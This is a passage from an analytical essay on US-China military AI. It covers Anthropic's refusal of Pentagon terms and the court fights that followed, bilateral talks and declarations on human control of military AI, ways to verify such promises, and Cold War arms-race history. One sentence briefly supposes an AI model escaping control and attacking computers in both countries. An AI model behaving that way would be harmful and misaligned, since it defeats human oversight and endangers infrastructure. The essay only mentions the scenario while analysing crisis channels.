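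Anthropic has also stayed in business. The government's lawyers pointed out that the company's valuation had risen during the dispute, although Lin attributed the rise to the injunction that kept the worst measures from taking effect. By October the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its filing, it listed the Pentagon among the risks to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and warned that its views on AI safety might bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). In November 2020, by contrast, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech, and Ma did not sue.

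The administration's disorder is further evidence against fusion. It told contractors in July to remove a product and in August to wait, and it banned a company whose newest model its own intelligence agencies wanted to use. A state that had merged its companies with its armed forces would be unlikely to act this way. But the disorder doesn't make the government's pressure on a company any less real.

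Anthropic could refuse to supply Claude for the two uses it had ruled out, and Washington never forced it to, so "fusion" is the wrong word for the American system. But a PLA planner cares less about Anthropic's rights than about whether American forces can get a leading model for any purpose their government considers lawful. They can, because other labs have accepted those terms. The difference between the American and Chinese systems therefore matters much less to that planner than to an American citizen or investor.

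### What Beijing can learn from a refusal

A lab's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is credible when it costs more money than an insincere company would give up. Suppose Beijing sees an even chance that a lab is sincere about its limits. A sincere lab would refuse 90 percent of the time, however much money it lost. A lab that only wants to look principled might refuse 70 percent of the time if that cost little, but 10 percent of the time if billions of dollars were at stake. Beijing should then raise its estimate that the lab is sincere to 56 percent after a refusal that cost little, and to 90 percent after one that cost billions.

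Anthropic's refusal was much closer to the kind that requires a sacrifice. Hegseth had announced the penalties two days before Amodei turned the terms down, so the company knew roughly what it was risking. It may also have expected to gain public sympathy, and perhaps customers and recruits, which would make the refusal somewhat less convincing. Chinese observers could easily follow the story, since the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) carried a report in April on the refusal, the lawsuits and Lin's injunction.

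Even if Beijing had fully believed Anthropic's refusal, it would have learned little about the danger to China. One limit protects Americans from surveillance, and the other rested on Claude's current unreliability, so Anthropic could drop it when its models improve. Anthropic's rules for military use already allowed offensive cyber operations, which concern China far more than either ban. Anthropic had never promised to stay out of a conflict with China, though it showed that it would accept losses to keep its word.

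The government's reaction could also make other labs less likely to refuse. If four equally capable labs each have a 50 percent chance of refusing some military use, independently of the others, then once one has refused, the chance that the other three will too is 12.5 percent. If punishing the first lab cuts each of the others' chance of refusing to 20 percent, the chance that all three refuse falls to 0.8 percent. Real labs influence one another, and anger at the punishment might push some toward refusing, but so far the competitors have signed.

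Anthropic held to a limit despite severe consequences, but Washington refused to let a supplier's limit bind the military. A Chinese planner could reasonably conclude that company promises can't restrain American forces. The dispute is weaker evidence that the United States has hostile plans, because a government that only wanted to defend itself would also object to a supplier having a veto. Beijing would certainly object if a Chinese supplier had one.

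The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit held that it did so because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Lin concluded that the company was punished for criticizing the government in public, and thought officials might have quietly made a deal with it afterward. If Lin is right, a lab may still be able to negotiate limits as long as it keeps quiet about them. Such limits could restrict how American forces use a model, but they could not reassure Beijing, which would not know about them.

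If Anthropic won before the full D.C. Circuit, labs could insist on limits publicly and expect to lose the contract but not their other business. More of them might do so, and Beijing would have somewhat more reason to think that a company's limits would last. But each refusal would be weaker evidence that a company was sincere, because a lab that cared only about its image could also take the risk. The Pentagon could still buy from a lab that had no limits.

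## Whether the labs' work has made military AI restraint harder to negotiate

Company promises can't bind American forces, so any limits that would reassure China have to come from governments. Critics of the labs' Pentagon work say it has made such limits harder to agree on, which could happen in three ways.

The most obvious way the labs' work could make restraint harder to negotiate is by making the military dependent on their models. Once officers plan operations and choose targets with these models, they will resist an agreement that takes the models away, and every new use gives another office a reason to object. The labs' work could also damage the United States' standing, because a government that hires OpenAI and Google for war looks hypocritical when it asks others to hold back. An agreement also needs a way to detect cheating, which is difficult when the models run inside classified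 networks.

Governments kept trying to agree limits on military AI, through treaties, declarations, votes and understandings between leaders, while the labs moved into defense. If the labs' work were a serious obstacle, agreements should have become rarer or weaker as that work grew. There might also be cases of officials rejecting a limit because it would have restricted a commercial model. No such case is publicly known, though negotiators are seldom that frank.

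### Declarations and votes

In February 2023 the United States and China both endorsed a short call to action in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the same meeting Washington presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it voluntarily commit to legal reviews, testing, trained operators and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 governments had joined by the end of 2024, but China had not.

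The first version of the declaration also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that from the final version in November 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use of its models. The labs' contracts therefore don't explain the weaker text or China's absence from the declaration.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, mostly asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted for it and China abstained. Both countries have preferred to leave the subject to expert talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any member can block a result because decisions require consensus. Washington has wanted voluntary rules there. Beijing says it would accept a treaty, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. The United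 States supported another resolution in 2024, but in November 2025 it and Russia voted against the next one in the Assembly's disarmament committee. China abstained again.

The United States and China have not endorsed the same REAIM text since The Hague. About 60 countries, including the United States, backed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

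The clearest understanding between the two countries came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but they set up no way to verify it.

| | Diplomacy | Labs' defense work at the time |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2023** | Both countries endorse the call to action in The Hague | OpenAI bans military use |
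| **December 2023** | UN resolution: US for, China abstains | OpenAI's ban still stands |
| **September 2024** | Seoul blueprint: US endorses, China does not | OpenAI has dropped its ban; the work is small |
| **November 2024** | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use | Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all seek defense work |
| **November 2025** | UN resolution: US against, China abstains | Four labs hold awards of up to $200 million each |
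| **February 2026** | A Coruña: neither signs | OpenAI signs for classified networks three weeks later |
| **May 2026** | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to new AI talks | Eight companies have agreed to serve classified networks |
| **September 2026** | AI dialogue and incident channel | 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil |
| **November 2026** | Understanding on human involvement, by the American account | ChatGPT and Grok have joined Gemini on GenAI.mil |

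Agreements and refusals appear throughout the table. China did not join the Political Declaration when the labs were doing almost nothing for the Pentagon, yet agreed to talks when they were doing a great deal. The American position changed more sharply, moving from support to opposition in 2025 and then partly back toward support.

### A change of president

Washington began turning against limits in early 2025, before the labs received their first large awards in June and July. In February, a month after Trump took office, the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The text was mostly about civilian uses, and China signed it. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The UN vote in November and the refusal in A Coruña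 fit that general objection, and the United States could have taken both positions whether or not the Pentagon was using any particular company's model.

A critic can answer that the labs' defense work and the US resistance to international rules both came from the administration's priorities. Hegseth wanted speed, so he brought in the labs and removed rules, and an administration with those priorities was never going to welcome new international ones. That may well be true, and if so, the US would not have signed the declaration in A Coruña even if the labs had refused the work.

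The argument that the labs' work hurt US standing has a similar problem with dates. The United States had better standing in 2023, when the leading labs kept away from weapons and Washington was asking other countries to join its declaration, but China still declined. By 2026 Chinese officials were accusing Washington of using technology companies for military ends, roughly as one would expect if it had lost standing. However, the Trump administration was hardly asking other countries to accept limits at the UN or in A Coruña, so it had little occasion to use its standing.

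American standing may matter more with other governments. About 60 endorsed the Seoul text and only 35 endorsed the one in A Coruña, although the texts were not identical. Delegates in Spain told Reuters that strained relations between Washington and Europe had made some governments hesitate. American conduct may therefore have reduced the number of signatures, but more because of the quarrel with allies than because of the labs' work.

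### Which weapons China would ban

China's position was an obstacle of its own. In 2018 Chinese diplomats said they supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A paper that China submitted to the Geneva talks in 2022 divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

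- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills without regard to conditions, scenarios or targets.
- It learns by itself and can go beyond what people expected of it.

If a weapon must meet all of these conditions to be banned, the ban covers almost nothing that an army would want. A drone that finds and attacks its own targets would escape the ban if it had a working off switch, or if it never learned anything after leaving the factory. China could sign such a treaty and the PLA could keep every system in its known purchasing requests. Beijing may have chosen a narrow opening position that it expected to widen in negotiation, but it has not said which further weapons it would give up.

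China proposes banning a category of weapons but defines it so narrowly that it covers almost none. The Pentagon requires "appropriate" human judgment without defining the term, so American policy rules out no particular weapon. Negotiators faced this difficulty before any frontier lab had a large contract, and they would still face it if every lab gave up defense work.

### Beijing, New York and Washington

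Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to a new round of talks on AI safety, and officials from the trade side followed up. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the first conversation in New York on Sunday, September 20, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng was meeting Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative. Only one sentence of the article, at the end, is about AI. At a briefing four days later, China's commerce ministry called the conversation the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A Chinese report on the same briefing, Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), says He and Bessent led the dialogue. Neither government announced any result from the first round.

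After Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements match closely except in what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. If the two governments can't publish the same name for the technology, they probably won't agree soon on a definition of an autonomous weapon.

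The incident channel could help if a model escaped control and started attacking computers in both countries. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, if an American model searching a Chinese power company's network for flaws accidentally switched off part of the grid, Washington would have to admit that it was inside the network to use the channel. The channel is likely to work best for accidents that embarrass neither side, and few accidents in secret military programs fit that description.

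ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This promise doesn't mention AI, but it may be more useful for military restraint than those that do, because officers who can reach each other quickly have a better chance of preventing retaliation for a machine's mistake. The report calls the Chinese statement light on details and says the summit brought no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen, of a research group in Beijing, still thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the calmer relationship last longer.

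Both governments had reasons to talk that had little to do with limits. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about Chinese progress and weaknesses. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. China said it was willing to continue the exchanges. But when a reporter asked on October 8 when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking "the competent department", Wallstreetcn reported.

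The next round was due in November. Bessent told an audience in New York on November 10 that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as hoping to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". Neither side is known to have published a separate date or any results for the November round.

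### What Bessent said and what Xinhua printed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. The Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, each of which would restrict the two armies differently.

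| Bessent's words | What it would require, read literally |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" | A person takes part in every decision, down to supply orders |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | A person has some control over large actions, and software may handle small ones alone |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | A person takes part in starting the operation; what follows is open |

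The war with Iran shows how much the choice of wording matters. People in Washington decided to start that war, so the campaign would have complied with the last wording even if software had chosen all 13,000 targets without review. The first wording required a person to be "involved" in every strike, but Bessent did not say what that person would have to do, so an officer who approved a list of a hundred targets with one click would count as "involved".

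China's published account contains none of the three. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xinhua (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should improve communication, guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. It says Trump proposed cooperation in farm products, energy and superintelligence. It does not mention weapons or military decisions in connection with AI, and none of the four Chinese officials it lists as present commands troops.

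Xi's sentence is broad enough to cover the military, and Chinese defense spokespeople have called for human control of weapons since at least 2023, so Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately. But Beijing included the 2024 sentence about nuclear weapons in its own summary and did not do the same with this broader military promise. That suggests that it regards the promise as less than a commitment, or that Bessent heard something more specific than Xi intended. Trump said that the two leaders had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not settled on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

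The understanding still counts against the strongest form of the critics' claim, that Washington and Beijing could not agree on limits while the labs were moving into the Pentagon. The two governments reached it when the labs' involvement with the Pentagon was at its deepest, and even though a new American chip rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Beijing has retaliated over chips before, so if chip controls didn't prevent an understanding, the labs' contracts were unlikely to.

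The two governments' promise is much weaker evidence against the milder claim that the labs' work makes serious limits harder to negotiate. The Pentagon's directive already required human judgment, and China already called for human control, so neither government gave up a weapon or a planned use. Governments can make that kind of promise under almost any conditions. To test the milder claim, one of them would have to propose a limit that would restrict military operations, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target, and no such proposal is publicly known.

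Written orders would be better evidence of whether the understanding matters. Michael wants the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons. If a new version requires a person to approve each strike, Bessent's first wording will have had some effect, or will at least describe American practice. If a new version loosens the present rule, Beijing will have reason to think the understanding meant very little.

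### How dependence changes the bargain

The argument from dependence is right that officers will defend tools they have come to rely on, but it covers only the American side of a negotiation. The same tools also make American restraint more valuable to China, which may then offer more in exchange for it.

Suppose the United States and China consider a rule requiring careful human review of every strike, which would slow targeting. Each side loses something by following the rule and gains something when the other follows it. The numbers here are invented, and China's loss from following the rule stays at 2 throughout.

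| | Labs not involved | Some reliance on labs | Heavy reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost to the US of following the rule** | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| **Gain to the US from Chinese compliance** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Gain to China from American compliance** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Net result for the US** | +1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| **Net result for China** | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Outcome** | China refuses | Both gain by agreeing | The US refuses |

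At first China has no reason to accept a rule restraining military AI, because American forces without the labs' models would not be fast enough to worry it. Once the labs supply their models, both countries gain from the rule. If the Pentagon comes to depend heavily on the models, Washington refuses the rule instead. The labs' work can therefore make agreement possible and later prevent it, and a single trend line from 2023 to 2026 would not show which was happening.

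Some evidence fits the middle column. Medeiros, the former National Security Council official, thought Chinese officials were more willing to discuss limits on AI than on nuclear arms because they saw an American lead. Beijing also agreed to the talks in May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. If American capability frightened Chinese leaders into talking, whatever the labs added to that capability helped the diplomacy. But trade officials ran the AI talks, which were part of a general improvement in relations that included tariff cuts and a truce over rare earths. China might have agreed to the talks for the sake of the truce. Anthropic was also under a Pentagon ban, so Mythos is better evidence about the effect of capability than of contracts.

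There is less evidence for the last column. Trump explained his reluctance to add guardrails by talking about keeping the American lead, not about tools the Pentagon couldn't do without. In one interview, Bessent praised the understanding on military AI, said that competition had nothing to do with it, and called the labs' lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The Pentagon has also shown that it can give up a particular model. It replaced Claude in most of its systems within about six months, though it switched to other models rather than doing without.

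Dependence also matters only for uses that someone wants to limit, such as targeting and cyber operations. Nobody proposes to stop soldiers from summarizing documents, which is most of what they do with the models. If officers get used to an AI system that produces hundreds of targets a day, they will see a rule requiring them to consider each one for ten minutes as a large loss. At 340 targets a day, this would take about 57 hours of work, or six officers on ten-hour shifts. An army could easily spare six officers and would mind the delay much more than the extra staffing.

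### Checking a promise about software

Even if both sides wanted a strict rule, they would have trouble checking whether the other was following it. Models are much harder to inspect than missiles, and a rule on human control is harder still to check because it covers how people use a machine in the minutes before an attack. An inspector who found a language model in a command post could not tell from the software whether officers had thought about its recommendations.

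The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial answer in 2013. An army would keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw and decided. It would hand over only a hash, a short string of characters computed from the record. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but changing even one letter of the record would produce a different hash. If a rival later questioned an attack, the army could open that one record, and inspectors could confirm that nobody had altered it.

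Such records would allow spot checks. If five percent of attacks had gone ahead without a proper human decision and inspectors opened 50 records at random, they would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). With ten records, the chance would be about 40 percent. The method has two serious weaknesses. An army could fail to record the attacks it wanted to hide, and a perfect record may show only that an officer pressed a button. If one person working ten-hour shifts had reviewed all of Maven's targets in Iran, that person would have had less than two minutes per target. Nobody outside the military knows how many reviewers there were, or whether two minutes would have been enough.

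Neither government is likely to accept even this in the near future, because the records would show how its forces find their targets. The understandings they have reached need little checking. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its own, so each side can expect the other to keep the Lima promise out of self-interest. But rules that slow down ordinary targeting would tempt both sides to cheat, so inspection matters for those rules.

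The labs make verification somewhat harder. Their models do many jobs, so banning the models themselves is not feasible, and the Pentagon wants each new version within a month. But a targeting program the government wrote itself would be just as secret. Maven was already classified when its software did little more than recognize objects in video. Commercial suppliers may even reveal more than a government laboratory would. Foreign analysts know about OpenAI's engineers at combatant commands, Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's objections to them because reporters and judges could obtain the companies' contracts and emails.

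A lab could also keep signed records of which versions it had delivered and when, similar to the logs that Zhang Aoran of Fudan wanted from the Pentagon. The PLA often has no supplier that could do this, because it can download DeepSeek or Qwen and run the model offline. An inspector could check that the PLA's copy had the same hash as the public file, but the hashes would no longer match once the PLA trained its copy on military data.

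## Whether firms with defense interests drive races: the Cold War record

Defense suppliers can speed up an arms race, even if the rival never notices them, by persuading their own government that it is falling behind. The Cold War is a good test of this idea because the US government has released many of its forecasts of Soviet strength, and satellites and spies later showed how wrong they were.

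President Eisenhower had just fought over two of those forecasts when he gave the best-known warning about the defense industry's influence. *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address*, broadcast on January 17, 1961, warned of "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". The word "unsought" includes influence that companies gain without trying. A senator with a missile plant in their state, for example, will worry about Soviet missiles whether or not the company lobbies them. In a less famous passage, Eisenhower feared that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite", a description that fits a frontier lab better than an aircraft factory.

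Herbert York, a physicist who had run the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory and then Eisenhower's Pentagon research office, developed the warning in *Race to Oblivion* (1970). He described "hard-sell technologists" who used the panic over Soviet successes to promote their own projects, and argued that American decisions had set the pace for most steps in the nuclear arms race.

The political scientist James Kurth offered a more mechanical explanation in 1973. He noticed that when a big aerospace production line neared the end of one contract, the Pentagon tended to give it another for a similar weapon. Lockheed's missile division, for example, built the Polaris submarine missile, then Poseidon, then Trident. On this account, the government awards the new contracts to keep skilled workers and a rare factory available. This doesn't require anyone to lie about the enemy, although an alarming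 forecast makes the next contract easier to defend.

### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bisons, new Soviet bombers that seemed able to reach the United States. US Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had about twice that many. The CIA history *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* concludes that the attachés had apparently seen the same ten planes fly past in different formations.

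*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on how Air Force analysts projected a large Soviet bomber fleet from a few planes. The analysts estimated the floor space of the Moscow factory, assumed that it ran two shifts, and added a second factory that nobody had seen. They also calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to attack the targets they thought Moscow wanted to hit, so they expected the Soviets to build about 500. The US government's joint forecast, the 1956 national estimate, was that the Soviets could have that many within four or five years.

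CIA economists found the Air Force's error by studying the numbers painted on the tails of Soviet bombers. The last digits ran only from 0 to 4, which meant that the factory built planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane in the summer of 1956 also disproved an Air Force claim that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bison bombers, according to CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*. The president's son and aide John Eisenhower compared two editions of the official forecast in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The 1957 edition still predicted 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers by 1960, while the 1958 edition predicted 100 to 200. The Soviets ultimately built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 of another heavy bomber, the Bear.

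The Air Force and Boeing, which made the B-52 bomber, gained most from the high numbers. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than Eisenhower had asked for, and by 1962 Boeing had built 744 B-52s. But some people had wanted more bombers before there was evidence of a gap, and the air show gave them a better argument. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a presidential commission in January 1948 wanted 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable.

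### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A new national estimate in November predicted 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962. Kaplan writes that there was no solid evidence for this figure. The Air Force had earlier expected 500 Soviet bombers, and when they failed to appear, it used the same number for missiles.

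Here a company did try to influence the estimate. Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM, employed Thomas Lanphier, a war hero with friends in Air Force intelligence, as assistant to its president. In the summer of 1958, Lanphier told Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. The two men took the complaint to the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Dulles had a committee search for the missing tests, and it found none. The Soviets had fired six ICBMs, and Lanphier's sources had probably also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

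Lanphier then said, against Convair's interest, that in the company's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. If the Soviets had run only six, the forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960 had to be wrong. Dulles's staff came to the same conclusion over the following months. Symington and John Kennedy, who won the 1960 election, kept warning the public about a missile gap.

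By early 1960 the intelligence services disagreed openly, and their forecasts lined up with their budgets.

| | Soviet ICBMs expected by mid-1961 | Stake in the number |
|---|---|---|
| **Air Force** | 200 | A high count justified more American missiles |
| **CIA** | 140 | No weapons to buy, but a wish for a larger part in military analysis |
| **Army and Navy** | 50 | A low count left more money for them |
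| **Later finding** | about 4 | |

The last figure is from Day, in *Of myths and missiles*. The Air Force's forecast was four times the Army and Navy's, and self-interest probably explains much of that difference. But the Army and Navy had reason to guess low, and their forecast was still about twelve times too high. Most of the error came from ignorance. American analysts could not see most of the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders encouraged them to imagine the worst. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes Khrushchev telling his son that what mattered was "that Americans believed in our power".

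Satellites settled the question of how many missile launchers the Soviet Union had. The first successful one, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (September 1961) lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50 and predicting about 250 by mid-1963.

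The United States was ahead throughout the supposed missile gap. Its first Atlas ICBM was ready in September 1959, and the Soviets had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960. Early in 1961, Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* counted ten Atlases and two submarines on patrol with 16 Polaris missiles each, and reported plans for 500 Minuteman ICBMs. The plans grew after the gap disappeared, and by 1967 the Air Force had 1,000 Minutemen. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said that year that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

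So the false forecast helped to produce real missiles. Convair gained less from them than its rival Boeing, which built the Minuteman, and the Air Force retired Convair's Atlas in 1965. Convair's larger contribution came earlier, when it kept the Atlas program going "largely with its own funds", as Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* puts it, while the government was paying for other weapons. A supplier that develops something without being asked gives its government a choice it would not otherwise have, and the AI labs have done much the same with their models.

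Eisenhower's conduct shows that alarm did not always persuade. In 1958 he had an aide find out why the predicted Soviet bombers had never appeared. The answer made him confident enough to resist much of the pressure over missiles. Members of Congress lacked this reason for confidence because they did not know about the U-2 or the disagreement among the services. In a 1968 talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA held that the official estimates contributed to the crisis "but they did not cause it".

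### Multiple warheads

The push for multiple-warhead missiles came more from engineers than from frightened forecasters. In the early 1960s, American engineers were learning to release several satellites from one rocket, each into its own orbit. The same technique lets one missile drop several warheads on separate targets. A submarine with 16 Poseidon missiles, each carrying ten warheads, could threaten 160 targets.

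The reasons for building the weapon changed while the work continued. Planners first wanted to cover more targets without buying more missiles. Later they stressed that more warheads could overwhelm Moscow's new missile defenses. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to severely limit such defenses, but the United States kept deploying the warheads. The political scientist Ted Greenwood studied the program in 1975 and found that no single group was behind it. The laboratories, the Air Force, the Navy and McNamara's office each wanted it for their own reasons.

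But the United States was also responding to a real Soviet program. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019) describes the 1975 account given by the author's grandfather, the arms control official Paul C. Warnke. In that account, the Soviets moved toward missile defense, the Americans responded with defenses and multiple warheads, and the Soviets began to copy them. The elder Warnke compared the two countries to "apes on a treadmill". Both accounts can be right, because Soviet defenses gave Washington a reason to want multiple warheads and the satellite work let engineers supply them quickly. Commercial language models put the Pentagon in a similar position, since the technology was ready before anyone had decided what the military needed it for.

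### Evidence against the industry theory

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, the Air Force's research institute, thought that York and others had generalized from one mistake. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he compared 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, taken from the defense secretaries' annual statements beginning in 1962, with what the Soviets had deployed by 1972. The forecasts were systematically too low. He had picked statements in which overestimates should have been easy to find, because the secretary used them to defend his budget and had said that their upper figures exceeded those of the intelligence services.

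Wohlstetter argued that even during the missile gap, when Americans overestimated Soviet ICBMs, they underestimated the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe by roughly as much. The September 1961 estimate, which put the number of medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, fits his account. He also showed that American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply from its level of 1956 to 1961. If suppliers had been driving the race, that spending should have fallen less, though the Vietnam War gave many of them other work.

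Wohlstetter added the logical objection that an exaggerated threat can discourage a response as easily as provoke one. McNamara opposed a large missile defense partly because the Soviets could build enough missiles to defeat it. By the same logic, a lab that convinced Washington that the US could not outbuild China might strengthen the case for negotiating limits.

The two gaps came before the period Wohlstetter tested, so his findings do not rule out that the industry was responsible for them. He was also not a neutral witness. Kaplan points out that his 1959 article on the danger of a Soviet surprise attack relied on the same pessimistic estimates as the missile gap, although Wohlstetter rejected simple counts of missiles. RAND got its figures from the Air Force and did not know that other services had much lower ones. The Soviet build-up that Washington later underestimated may also have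 been partly a response to the Minuteman missiles.

Harold Brown, who succeeded York as the Pentagon's research chief and later became defense secretary, doubted that American choices mattered much to Moscow. "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build," he told Congress in 1979. If he was right, American companies could waste a lot of American money without speeding up the Soviet buildup. But weapons take years to develop, so Soviet production in the 1970s could have been a late response to American decisions in the early 1960s. In 1983 the CIA also concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, which makes it harder to treat Brown's remark as a general rule.

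Matthew Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) is the most useful of these works for judging the labs. Evangelista found that new American weapons usually started with scientists and officers, who promoted an idea until Congress and the White House accepted it. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central planning discouraged such initiative, so new weapons usually started with the leaders, who often ordered them after seeing what the Americans had done. American-style lobbying therefore can't explain the Soviet half of the race. But the finding also makes American promoters more important, because their projects could lead Soviet leaders to order weapons in response.

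China only partly fits the Soviet pattern. Its leaders set the goal of military AI, but hundreds of private firms bid for the PLA's contracts, and some presumably tell officers that the Americans are ahead.

### What industry explains

Historians generally use industry and rivalry between the services to explain which weapons the United States bought and how many. The choice of a Boeing missile over a Convair one, or of 1,000 Minutemen when some White House advisers would have accepted fewer, is hard to explain without these two factors. Historians generally trace the Cold War itself to other causes, such as the quarrels over Germany and Eastern Europe, which began when American arms makers were shrinking after the Second World War.

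The end of the Cold War is a good test of this view. In the fall of 1993 William Perry, then deputy defense secretary, invited the heads of the leading defense companies to dinner and told them to expect deep and lasting cuts. Over the next two decades mergers reduced more than 75 firms to five, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. An industry able to create a rival would have done so then, but this one could only take advantage of a rivalry that already existed, as it had in the 1950s.

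The same distinction applies to AI. American fear of China is older than the labs' defense work, so that work can't have created it. The labs might still influence how fast the US government moves, which safeguards it drops and whether it thinks a slowdown is possible.

### What the labs stand to gain

Defense sales give the labs little reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's Pentagon award, even if paid to its full ceiling, would have equaled only about 1.2 percent of the $17 billion the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. Lauren Dailey, who bought technology for the Pentagon in Silicon Valley, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" there. Convair's missile business, by contrast, had one customer. Palantir and the drone maker Anduril are closer to that Cold War pattern, because military work is central to their business. Investors are also putting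 more money into such companies, with venture capital for defense technology rising from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025.

Regulation affects a frontier lab's income much more than Pentagon contracts do. If a testing rule delayed a new model by a month and cost Anthropic 5 percent of that month's revenue, the company would lose about $280 million at its third-quarter rate, more than the entire award. A lab therefore has a stronger motive to cite China when arguing against rules, or for cheap power and favorable chip policy, than when seeking Pentagon contracts.

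OpenAI cited the race with China in March 2025, when it sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. The company asked for relief from state AI laws, support for energy and data centers, and freedom to train on copyrighted works. It argued that if Chinese developers could use any data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". In 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked senators for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later he told them that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for the American lead.

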